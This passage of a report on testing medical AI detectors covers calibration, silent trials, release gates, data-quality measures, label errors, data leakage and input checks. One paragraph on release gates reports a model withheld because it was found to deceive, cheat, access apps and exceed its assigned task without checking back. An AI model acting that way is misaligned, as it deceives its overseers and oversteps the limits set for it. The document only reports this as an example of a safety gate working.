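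Systems that detect bleeding vary just as much. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review from October 2026, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% across research and commercial systems. In Stockholm, Järlevi and colleagues ran the three commercial systems on the same patients at each provider's default threshold, as a new customer probably would. The systems, all cleared for sale in Europe and the United States, found 61%, 64% and 90% of the bleeds.

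A lower positive predictive value can reflect a different mix of patients, a worse detector, or both, and the formula from the invented example can separate the two effects. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two tests of Rapid ICH, the product that Antulov and colleagues later tested in Denmark. In the first, about half the scans showed bleeding and 95.6% of alerts were correct. In the second, at a single hospital, 12% of scans showed bleeding and only 44.7% of alerts were correct. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the rarer bleeding would have lowered the share of correct alerts to about 74%. The rest of the fall came mainly from specificity, which was 95.3% in the first test and 84.4% in the second. The hospital could have predicted the effect of rarer bleeding from its own records, but it needed a local test to discover the lower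 specificity.

### Robustness and calibration

Average performance on ordinary scans may be a poor predictor of performance on rare or difficult ones, especially if the test leaves them out. Antulov and colleagues used a single scanner and excluded scans with motion or metal artefacts, so their figures do not cover other scanners or scans with these artefacts. Robustness tests deliberately create or collect such cases.

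To test how the detector handles noise, the hospital can take scans it has classified correctly, add graininess in steps to mimic a lower radiation dose, and count how many answers change at each step. Because each scan is compared with its own original, a few hundred scans can reveal a weakness. To test the effect of different equipment, the hospital can reconstruct the same raw data with thick and thin slices, then compare results across the scanners it owns. A simulation cannot fully imitate a new machine, so the hospital still needs real scans from each one.

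Unusual inputs need a different pass mark because the right response is often no answer. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) calls for stress tests with severe metal artefacts and anatomy unlike the training data before a system influences care. The hospital might add scans of the wrong body part and scans with missing slices. When the software does not analyse a scan, it must show this clearly, or staff may assume the scan is clear. Systems built on language models also need repeated runs of the same input, since their answers can vary.

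The calibration check matters most near the decision threshold. Suppose 400 scans near the threshold have stated probabilities averaging 10%, but 80 of them show bleeding instead of the expected 40 or so. The real chance of bleeding at the threshold is then about 20%, and the hospital is acting as if a miss were as bad as four false alerts rather than nine.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a system used at one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. Calibration over the whole range lets the hospital move the threshold when costs or the frequency of bleeding change. Calibration can't be checked if a detector gives a flag but no probability.

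*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how poor calibration affects costs when models either act automatically or pass an item to a person. A wrong action cost ten times as much as a review, so the models were allowed to act only when their confidence was above 90%. Under this rule, one poorly calibrated model had a cost of 0.99 per item. Rescaling all its confidence values by a single factor reduced this to 0.79. A better-calibrated model had a cost of about 0.25, although other differences between the models may explain some of that gap.

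An alternative to the formula is to choose the threshold that would have given the lowest loss on past data. This worked slightly better for the well-calibrated model. But for another model, when a wrong action was counted as 100 times as bad as a review, a threshold chosen this way gave a loss of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula. This happened because the choice was based on only a handful of errors.

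### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases in its intended setting while its outputs stay hidden from the people providing care. An archive test uses scans already collected and sorted, whereas a silent trial also tests the live connection that delivers images to the system. If sensitivity was 90% on archived scans but is 80% in the silent trial, the hospital should check for late, incomplete or misdirected images as well as a change in the patient mix.

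The trial can also show whether the system would improve on current practice. For every bleed, the hospital compares when the detector would have flagged the scan with when a radiologist opened it. If radiologists already open most urgent scans within ten minutes and the detector takes eight, it would save little time even if it caught every bleed.

Published trials vary in length and purpose. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months and later compared them with the actual outcomes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that used the results of its trial to configure its chest X-ray software and prepare the safety documents.

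There is no standard method for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against ground truth established in the clinic. This omission is serious because a silent trial is the last chance to collect radiologists' reports that the detector has not influenced.

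The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output appears to catch a mistake. In the Stockholm data, both radiologists missed eight bleeds that at least one AI system found. Those scans were old, but in a live trial a patient might still be treatable. A radiologist outside the clinical team could check disagreements promptly and report any confirmed bleed, while the study records the original reading.

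A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the flags. Staff may ignore the flags after too many false alerts, or trust them too much. A short supervised introduction is needed to test this.

### The release decision

Release should work as a gate, with someone other than the project's sponsor comparing the results with the pass marks. Part of the invented hospital's record might look like this:

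| Pass mark, fixed in advance | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: interval entirely above 85% | 347 of 385 bleeds, 90% (87% to 93%) | Yes |
| At most 600 false alerts per 10,000 scans | 475 | Yes |
| Older scanner: interval for sensitivity entirely above 75% | 31 of 39 bleeds, 79% (67% to 92%) | No |

The hospital lacks the evidence it said it would require for the older scanner, although the detector may still work well there, since the interval includes 90%. The hospital could release the detector for the other scanners and collect more scans with bleeds from the older one. Lowering the pass mark to 65% now would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

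A performance requirement is useful only if it measures the right thing. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* (2025) describes a hospital that tested AI tools on 10,000 past cases and then required more than 90% concordance in a three-month pilot. If concordance means simple agreement with radiologists, a bleeding detector that never raised an alert would pass, because it would agree with them on the roughly 95% of scans where they find no bleeding.

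Release gates can also stop a product that its developer has already scheduled. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI did not let greater capability make up for a failed safety requirement, but outsiders cannot judge from its phrase how far the model fell short.

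## Measuring whether the data fit the purpose

The hypothetical hospital could not approve the detector for its older scanner because the test included too few bleeds from that machine. Counting the bleeds from each scanner would have revealed the gap before anyone ran the detector. Most data quality measures are counts and comparisons like this. A measure becomes a requirement once the hospital decides what value is good enough for the intended use.

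### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is a set of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 introduces the terms with examples, and Part 2 contains the measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and the testing company SGS certifies organisations that meet them. Part 4 describes the processes involved, and Part 5 is for boards and other governing bodies that oversee the work. Part 6, a technical report from May 2026, covers ways to display the results.

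Part 2 lists 23 characteristics. Fourteen also appear in an older general standard. These include accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility (whether the data come from trustworthy sources), currentness (whether the data are the right age) and traceability. The other nine include balance (how evenly the data cover the categories), diversity, relevance, representativeness, similarity (how alike the samples are) and timeliness (how soon data about an event become available).

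Most of the measures are ratios. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as *X* = *A*/*B*, where *B* is the number of items a requirement applies to and *A* is the number that meet it. The table shows simple versions of seven measures. The traceability measure follows *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards organisation ETSI. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) applies the diversity measure, in which *p* is each group's share of the data, to medical data.

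| Characteristic | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | values present / values expected | Patients who are absent from the dataset altogether |
| Accuracy (syntactic) | valid values / values checked | A valid value that is wrong, such as age 45 entered as 54 |
| Accuracy (semantic) | values that match a trusted source / values checked | Errors in the trusted source |
| Consistency | records that break no rule / records checked | Errors that no rule covers |
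| Currentness | records recent enough for the task / records checked | Recent records from the wrong kind of patient |
| Traceability | items with a full documented history / items checked | Documentation that is complete but false |
| Diversity | 1 / (sum of *p*²) | Which groups are large and which are small |

Jung and colleagues showed some of these blind spots by deliberately damaging a table of hospital data. In one trial, they replaced half the values in each affected column with other values from the same column. Syntactic accuracy fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the wrong values were still valid. Consistency, which they measured through relationships between columns, fell by 0.887. In another trial, they divided numbers by 100 to imitate a wrong unit, and the share of values within the permitted range did not change.

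Some values look alarming but are harmless. Becker and colleagues found that the ages in a public set of heart recordings spanned 298 years, because its publishers had recorded every patient over 99 as 300 to protect privacy.

Balance and representativeness are both desirable in a dataset, but they can also conflict. If half the scans in a test set show bleeding, the set is balanced, but it does not represent a hospital where 5% of scans do. The hypothetical detector's positive predictive value would be 95% in that test and 49% in the hospital.

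### Where the pass marks come from

Part 2 provides measures of data quality but leaves users to set the thresholds for acceptable results. Under its final draft, the organisation chooses the measures, and a data quality requirement is a property of the data with acceptance criteria that depend on how the data will be used. Becker and colleagues, who collected 60 measures for medical AI, report that no thresholds exist for judging the results. They doubt that there will ever be universal thresholds, because the same defect matters more in some uses than in others.

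Jung and colleagues object that the formula for syntactic accuracy counts valid values without explaining how to decide whether a value is valid. Their software can learn the valid values from clean reference data, or an expert can list them. They conclude that software cannot calculate Part 2's representativeness ratio without an expert's judgement.

Suppose the patient's age is missing from 154 of the 7,700 scans in the hospital's test, which makes the age field 98% complete. This hardly matters unless someone plans to analyse the results by age. In that case, if most of the missing ages belong to unconscious trauma patients whom staff could not identify, the analysis leaves out many of the people most likely to have a bleed. A better requirement might be 98% overall and at least 95% in every department.

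Fixed limits work especially badly when one outcome is rare. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that wrong labels can seriously harm a model, particularly when they exceed 20% of the training data. In the hypothetical hospital, labeling every bleed as clear would make only 5% of the labels wrong.

### A test set with the wrong mix of scanners

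Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that wants to use the detector at all its sites. The sites have three types of scanner, and the test set contains them in different proportions from those in real use:

| Scanner type | Share of test set | Share of real use | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 88% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The total variation distance expresses the mismatch as one number. It is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs:

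½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30

So 30% of the test scans would have to come from a different scanner type for the two mixes to match. Jung and colleagues use this distance for categorical data and subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means a closer match.

If bleeding is equally common on all three types, the overall sensitivity is the average of the three sensitivities, weighted by each type's share. In the test set, that is 0.80 × 92 + 0.15 × 88 + 0.05 × 75, or 90.6%. In real use, it is 0.50 × 92 + 0.30 × 88 + 0.20 × 75, or 87.4%. For every 1,000 bleeds, the detector would miss 126, while the hospitals had expected about 95 based on the test.

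The difference could change the release decision. The hospital required the detector to find at least 340 of 385 bleeds. It would probably pass with the test set's mix of scanners, finding about 349 on average, but probably fail with the real mix, finding about 336.

Whether a distance of 0.30 is too large depends on how much sensitivity varies between scanner types. The error in the measured sensitivity is at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst scanner types, here 0.30 × 17, or 5.1 points. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point, the hospitals need a distance of at most 1/17, or about 0.06. If the three sensitivities were within 2 points of one another, a distance of 0.30 would cause an error of at most 0.6 points and would be acceptable.

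Coverage and diversity are cruder measures and would miss the problem. ETSI defines coverage as the share of expected categories that appear in the data, and gave a US census dataset 100% because all five racial categories were present. The scanner test would also score 100%, even with a single scan from type C. Diversity is little better, because its value would stay the same if the shares of types A and C were swapped. The distance between scanner mixes is also limited, because a test set with the right mix of scanners can still have the wrong mix of ages.

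### More data, reweighting or a narrower use

The most informative remedy is to collect more scans from type C. A test with 385 bleeds has only about 19 from these scanners, so the margin of error on the 75% is about 19 points. To reduce it to 5 points and get a reliable figure for type C, the hospitals would need 288 bleeds from these scanners. Collecting the scans takes time, and specialists have to establish the ground truth for each new one.

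Reweighting uses the scans the hospitals already have. Each scan is weighted by its scanner type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test set, which gives 0.625 for type A, 2 for type B and 4 for type C. The weighted sensitivity is 87.4%, the correct figure for real use. But this result depends heavily on those 19 bleeds, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 82.5% to 92.3%, so the detector would fail the requirement that the whole interval lie above 85%. Reweighting also cannot compensate for a scanner type that is missing from the test set.

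The hospitals could instead narrow the intended use to machine types A and B. Type A would then produce 62.5% of the scans the software reads and type B 37.5%, giving an expected sensitivity of 90.5%. The fifth of patients scanned on type C machines would get no flag, and their scans would wait in the ordinary queue. This is probably the best choice while the hospitals collect more type C scans, provided the software rejects images from those machines.

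None of these remedies improves the detector's performance on type C scans. To do that, the provider would have to add more such scans to the training data or give the existing ones more weight, and then repeat the test.

### When synthetic data help

Synthetic data are artificial records from a simulation or a generative model, and are most useful for training when real records are scarce or private. Jung and colleagues trained a model on synthetic patient records to predict falls and tested it on other synthetic records. Its F1 score, averaged over patients who fell and patients who did not, was 0.58. An earlier model, which they use for comparison, was trained on the same dataset and scored 0.56 on real patients. Both scores are modest, but they suggest that a model can learn something about real patients from artificial ones.

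Synthetic data are riskier in a test set. The provider could generate 269 variations of the 19 real type C bleeds to reach the required 288. The calculated margin of error would shrink to 5 points, but the test would still reflect only 19 patients. If none of the 19 had a bleed just under the brain's outer membrane, the variations would probably not include one either. Test reports should therefore give results for real and synthetic cases separately.

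Quality scores may not expose this problem, because simulated data can easily satisfy the rules behind the scores. ETSI gave a simulated jet engine dataset 100% for completeness, accuracy and consistency, even though three of the sensors it examined provided no information. A more useful check is to find the real image closest to each synthetic one and count how many different real images turn up. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) mentions this measure. If 1,000 synthetic scans all resemble the same 50 real ones, they add little variety.

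### Documentation an assessor can check

Many of these problems are visible only to someone who knows where the data came from. For personal data, the practices that Article 10 requires also cover the original purpose of collection. In its guide to the article, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), takes the view that a deployer who controls the input data must take the same measures as the provider. On that reading, the hospital group would need its own record of which scanners send images to the detector.

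A record for the group's test set might include these entries:

| Item | Entry | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 7,700 consecutive emergency scans from two sites | Pick 50 scans at random and find each in the hospital archive |
| Consent or other legal basis | Ethics approval covers software testing | Read the approval and check that the set excludes patients who objected |
| Labelling instructions | Two specialists read each scan; tiny bleeds count | Have another specialist follow the instructions on a sample |
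| Known gaps | No children; 19 bleeds from type C scanners | Repeat the counts and compare them with the intended use |

Measured sensitivity depends on the labelling instructions, as the earlier example of tiny bleeds showed. Knowing why the data were originally collected can reveal a selection bias that is otherwise hidden. For instance, scans that a hospital first collected for teaching may contain unusually clear examples.

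Checking whether an entry exists is easier than checking whether it is true. ETSI scored the documentation of the jet engine data at 75% because it adequately covered three of four required items, but not the units of some sensors. An assessor would learn more by tracing a sample of records, but even if all 50 sampled scans are found in the archive, as many as 6% of the whole set could still be untraceable.

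Documentation also needs updating. If the hospitals replace their type C scanners next year, the entry on known gaps will be out of date. The draft European dataset standard has a section on maintaining a dataset until its retirement, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025).

### Do quality scores predict performance?

Jung and colleagues tested this on the records of falls. They trained a model on undamaged data and then introduced several realistic faults into the records on which they tested it. Some nursing assessments and medical details went missing, some ages shifted by 100 years, and some diagnosis codes acquired typing errors. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell steadily:

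| Damaged cells in affected columns | AUROC | Values in permitted range | Syntactic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.500 | 0.975 |

The quality scores fell along with the model's performance, but some fell much more than others. The same loss of performance came with a fall of 0.025 in syntactic accuracy and 0.5 in the range measure. The share of complete records was zero throughout, because every record had at least one missing value even before the damage. The experiment therefore supports watching several scores for change, but it doesn't show that a given score corresponds to a given level of performance.

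Defects can also affect one another. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of document images, compared models before and after retraining on corrected labels. The corrections raised accuracy on a separate set of documents by at least 1.9 percentage points. They also changed how much text recognition affected accuracy, reducing the effect by up to 0.41 points in three models but increasing it by 0.45 points in a fourth. These shifts are small, but because they differ in direction, it is harder to predict what fixing one defect will achieve when others remain.

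Generic quality scores may be poor predictors of performance. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) called the relation between data characteristics and system behaviour "notoriously complex and difficult to establish". One standard measure improved as Jung and colleagues added typing errors to a hospital table. The measure gives higher scores to unique values, which makes sense for patient numbers but not for categories, where a misspelling creates a new unique value. Better data can also make a model look worse. Becker and colleagues point out that adding more varied patients and rare cases may lower average performance while making the system more useful in practice.

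The usual view is that data have quality only in relation to a stated use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds this principle in the ISO 8000 standards, under which the same data can meet one requirement and fail another. The test set with 80% type A scans would suit a hospital with that mix of scanners, but it misleads the group.

This reply is convincing, but it implies that a single overall score for a dataset is of little use, and it makes requirements harder to set in advance. The limit of 0.06 on the scanner mismatch came from the detector's sensitivity on each scanner type, which is unknown until someone runs the detector. The hospitals therefore need a pilot on separate scans, or reliable figures from the provider, before they can set the data requirements for the main test.

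## Finding wrong labels, leaked test data and broken input feeds

Even with detailed quality scores, someone still has to find and repair the faulty records. Wrong labels in a test set can make a good detector look poor. Leakage, where a model has already seen the test cases or their answers, inflates test results and can hide a detector's weakness. A broken input feed spoils a system's outputs even if the system passed a fair test.

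### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose whoever labels the invented hospital's 10,000 scans marks 2% of the 9,500 clear ones as bleeds. The labels now show 690 bleeds, of which 190 are false. The detector still flags 450 of the 500 real bleeds. If its false alerts are independent of the labelling errors, it also flags 5% of the 190, or 9.5 on average. Measured sensitivity is therefore

(450 + 9.5) / (500 + 190) = 67%

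although the true figure is still 90%. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the labels call 2% of the real bleeds clear, measured sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity slips from 95% to 94.9%. As with false alerts, the cause is that clear scans far outnumber bleeds.

The independence assumption matters because a calcium deposit can lead a tired radiologist and a detector to make the same mistake. If the detector flagged all 190 mislabelled scans, its measured sensitivity would be 640 of 690, or 93%, which is higher than its true sensitivity.

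A hospital that knows its labelling error rate can correct its results for the wrong labels. With *P* real bleeds and 2% of clear scans mislabelled, *P* + 0.02 × (10,000 − *P*) = 690, so *P* is 500. The same calculation for the 925 flagged scans gives the 450 correct flags. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* applied this kind of correction to its stroke results over a range of assumed error rates, because its data included only the readers' agreed answer and there was no way to measure how often they had differed. The correction is very sensitive to the assumed rate, so someone has to relabel a sample to get the rate right. In the invented hospital, assuming an error rate of 1% gives a sensitivity of 76%, and assuming 3% gives an impossible 111%.

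### Double labelling and adjudication

Some labels are wrong because a radiologist misread the scan, and others because the finding was recorded in a different report. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, a study at an Australian trauma centre, examined 20 head scans that a detector had flagged although the reports called them negative. A neuroradiologist judged nine of them positive, but a separate report had already described the bleeding in two of those nine. Labels taken from the first report alone would have been wrong for those two scans.

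The standard way to find errors is to have two people label the same scans without seeing each other's answers. Like accuracy, raw agreement is misleading when bleeds are rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists label 1,000 scans. They agree that 40 show bleeding and 940 are clear, and each reports bleeding on 10 scans that the other calls clear, so they agree on 98% of scans. Since each finds bleeding in 5%, they would agree by chance on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.79. A reader who marked every scan clear would have a kappa of zero with either radiologist.

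On the scale that Järlevi and colleagues used, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". The two neuroradiologists in the Danish study reached 0.98, disagreeing about bleeding on two of 844 scans, although Antulov and colleagues had excluded 36 scans that were incomplete or badly degraded. The neuroradiologists agreed less often on the type of bleed, in 57 of 63 cases. A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two readers who follow the same faulty instruction will make the same mistakes.

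Adjudication settles the disagreements. In Stockholm, a general radiologist reviewed the 385 positive or disputed scans and passed any that remained doubtful to a neuroradiologist. They confirmed 176 bleeds and rejected 209. If labelling everything twice is too much work, teams can estimate the error rate by labelling a sample twice. For *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, one radiologist labelled 10,000 studies. A second, who did not see the first set of labels, labelled a random subsample with extra cases from the rare class.

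Correcting labels only where the system disagrees with them can only raise the system's score, because errors shared by the system and the label go unnoticed. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, a study of software that looks for the parasite behind Chagas disease, three experts rescored the disputed images blind, mixed with 40 undisputed ones. They sided with the software on 6 of its 11 supposed false alarms and 3 of its 33 supposed misses. But they also rejected the label on 5 of the 20 images that both the label and the software had called negative. The numbers are small, but rechecking only the disputed images would have left those five misses by the software undetected.

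### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a model's own predictions to pick out labels that are probably wrong, so that people need to recheck only a fraction of them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method, which works like this for the 690 scans labelled as bleeds:

1. Divide the data into parts, commonly four. Train a model on three parts and predict the fourth, rotating until every scan has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
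2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class among scans carrying its label. Suppose this is 0.80 for bleeding and 0.97 for clear.
3. Place each scan in a class whose threshold it reaches, choosing the more probable if it reaches both. A scan labelled as a bleed with a 0.98 probability of being clear counts as a suspected error. One with a 0.60 probability of being clear reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out.
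4. Scale the counts up to the full number of labels. If the method places 600 of the 690 scans, 165 of them as clear, it estimates 690 × 165/600, or about 190 errors.
5. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the alternative, and send the most extreme to a person first.

Separate thresholds stop the model's overconfidence about one class from distorting the count. But the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual scan. Head scans probably break this assumption, since a clear scan with calcium deposits is more likely to be mislabelled than one without. A model trained on a consistent mistake may also learn to repeat it, and then it won't flag the label.

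### How common label errors are

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Crowd workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. These error rates are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged.

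Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong, double the earlier figure. They also found that 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their seven trained annotators began with guidelines that seemed adequate, but new edge cases kept forcing revisions, so the team started a second pass. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this work with an earlier relabelling and found that the two agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right.

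Guo also offers an easy way to find labels that may be wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 28% of those that one common classifier got wrong. A hospital that has trialled several detectors could therefore start by rereading the scans on which every detector's result differed from the label.

Label errors change which system looks best on some tests but not others, and a small audit is the only way to know whether they do. The 2021 audit found that correcting ImageNet did not change the ranking of models. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), experts audited a tenth of the financial test, which changed scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 52.8% and 62.8% of the examples checked in two tests of systems that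 turn questions into database queries. Correcting 100 examples raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first among 16.

If there are too many labels to check them all, the hospital should check the test set first. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, which describes another bleeding detector, explains that random errors in training data do limited harm, while errors in the test set distort the measured performance. After any correction, the hospital should recalculate its baseline and keep the old labels on file. Otherwise, a later change in sensitivity might be due only to the new labels.

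### How leakage inflates scores

The most common form of leakage in medical imaging is having the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment that split one set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same person could appear in both sets, but 66% when each person's slices were kept together. Neighbouring slices share anatomy, head position and scanner noise, so a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Splitting the data correctly is often easy. In a widely used malaria dataset of 27,558 cell images from about 200 patients, every filename identifies the slide, but *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split the cells at random.

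Duplicates have the same effect. A file fingerprint finds exact copies, but finding resized or re-exported ones requires comparing the images themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* warns that public datasets can also share source images, so a test on a "different" dataset may not be independent.

A sound split divides the data by patient. *Long Short-Term Memory–GPT-4 Integration for Interpretable Biomedical Signal Classification* describes the procedure: list the patients, shuffle them, assign 70% to training, 15% to validation (used for tuning) and 15% to testing, move each patient's data together, and check that no patient appears in more than one set. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, duplicates and altered copies must also stay in the same set as the original, and any step that learns from the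 data, such as filling in missing values, should use only the training set.

A hospital that buys a finished detector can't check the training set, but it can ask the provider which hospitals and dates the training scans came from. It can then test the detector on later scans from patients whose data the provider never received.

Leakage can also come from inputs recorded after the outcome, as with the sepsis model that learned from clinicians' own treatment decisions. If a bleeding detector also read the patient's record, a note that someone had called a neurosurgeon would reveal the diagnosis. A single input that predicts the outcome almost perfectly is a warning sign. Developers can fix the leak by using the time stamp on every entry to rebuild each record as it stood when the system would have run, then retraining and retesting the system.

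### Test questions in a language model's training text

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the tests people use to judge them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that test questions get in through copied files, blog posts and teaching materials, or because a developer adds them deliberately.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect of leaked test data by training small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. The copies raised scores, but the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised the answers without getting better at mathematics.

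Some recent models have memorized nearly all of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models, which have not been trained further as assistants, a few examples from a test and let them continue. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems and solutions in the programming test HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong. This correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

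A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no tool that detects leaked test data reliably in all settings. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ordinary training measures don't reveal a leak either, because its effect looks just like real improvement. It recommends using withheld versions of a test, or new tests written after the training data were collected. A hospital that wants a language model to extract findings from radiology reports can do this easily by testing the model on its own recent, unpublished reports.

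### Checking live inputs

Input feeds usually break because of a change in the systems that supply the data. For example, a software update alters the units, a form loses a field, a department renames a code, or a server delivers yesterday's data. Re-running a model test may not expose the fault. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) explains that when a system retrains on incoming data, the test examples held back from that data are probably corrupted in the same way, so the new model passes the test and then fails in use.

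The usual defence is a schema, a written description of what valid data look like. It lists each field's type, whether the field is required and which values it may take, according to *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023). Software compares every new batch with the schema, but such checks miss any fault they don't test for. For example, *SurvBench* (2025), a tool for preparing hospital records, stops if a required column is missing, but it checks only column names, so a column whose units had changed would pass.

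The invented hospital could run these five checks on every scan before the detector sees it. The limits are illustrative:

| Check | Fault it catches | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The scan is an adult head CT without contrast dye | Wrong body part or a misrouted series | **Reject:** the detector gives no answer and the screen shows "not analysed" |
| All slices and required fields are present | Lost images or missing fields | **Hold:** a technician requests the scan again |
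| Air around the head measures between −1,050 and −950 Hounsfield units, the CT density scale | Changed units or a shifted scale | **Hold:** a technician checks the scanner; after three failures in a row, use the fallback for that scanner |
| The scanner and series codes are on the approved list | Renamed codes or an unregistered source | **Hold:** a person corrects the code or approves the new one |
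| The scan arrived within five minutes, and the last half hour was not empty | A delayed or stopped feed | **Fallback:** radiologists read scans in the order doctors marked them urgent |

A hold must apply only to the detector's answer. The scan stays in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist can open it at any time. The fourth check, which examines the source, also gives some protection against deliberate corruption.

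Limits that are too tight cause false alarms, which staff learn to ignore. At 10,000 scans a month, about 14 arrive each hour. If the average rate were steady, about one half hour in 1,000 would have no scans by chance, so a half-hour limit would cause a false alarm roughly every three weeks. Nights are quieter, so the hospital would need a longer limit then.

When a check fails, the data may be wrong or the schema may be out of date. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a widely used tool that lets a person decide which. If the hospital has bought a new scanner, for example, the right response is to test the detector on its scans and then add the scanner's code to the list. None of the five checks would detect a scan filed under the wrong patient, or drift in data that remain valid.

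### Why these faults persist

Most of these remedies are old and cheap, so the faults persist largely for organisational reasons. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States about high-stakes projects in areas such as health and conservation. They use the term "data cascades" for early data problems that compound and cause harm later. They report that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a project. These figures come from people who agreed to talk about data problems, so they don't show how common cascades are in AI projects in general.

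The interviews suggest that the cause is incentives, because organisations reward work on models and undervalue work on data. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that data work is often spread over several teams. In the invented hospital, a technician who renames a series has no reason to know that the detector depends on the old name, and the radiologists affected by the change don't control the scanner.

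Later studies describe some progress on automation. Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) had replaced looking through data by hand with automatic tests for missing values and impossible ranges. One had written tests that stop the whole process when data quality falls too low. But general tests can leave out checks that a particular system needs. *PrismaDV* (2026) illustrates this with a fictitious company, modelled on common practice, whose engineers add the missing test only after bad data gets through.

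Fear of blame may also keep faults hidden. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) interviewed 14 EU practitioners about data quality under regulation. The interviewers expected that some might not speak openly because of the risk to their organisations, and assured participants that they were not assessing compliance. A hospital could likewise let staff report a broken feed without blame. It could also name one owner for each feed, and require anyone changing a scanner or a code to tell that person first.

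## Monitoring performance when the true outcomes are known

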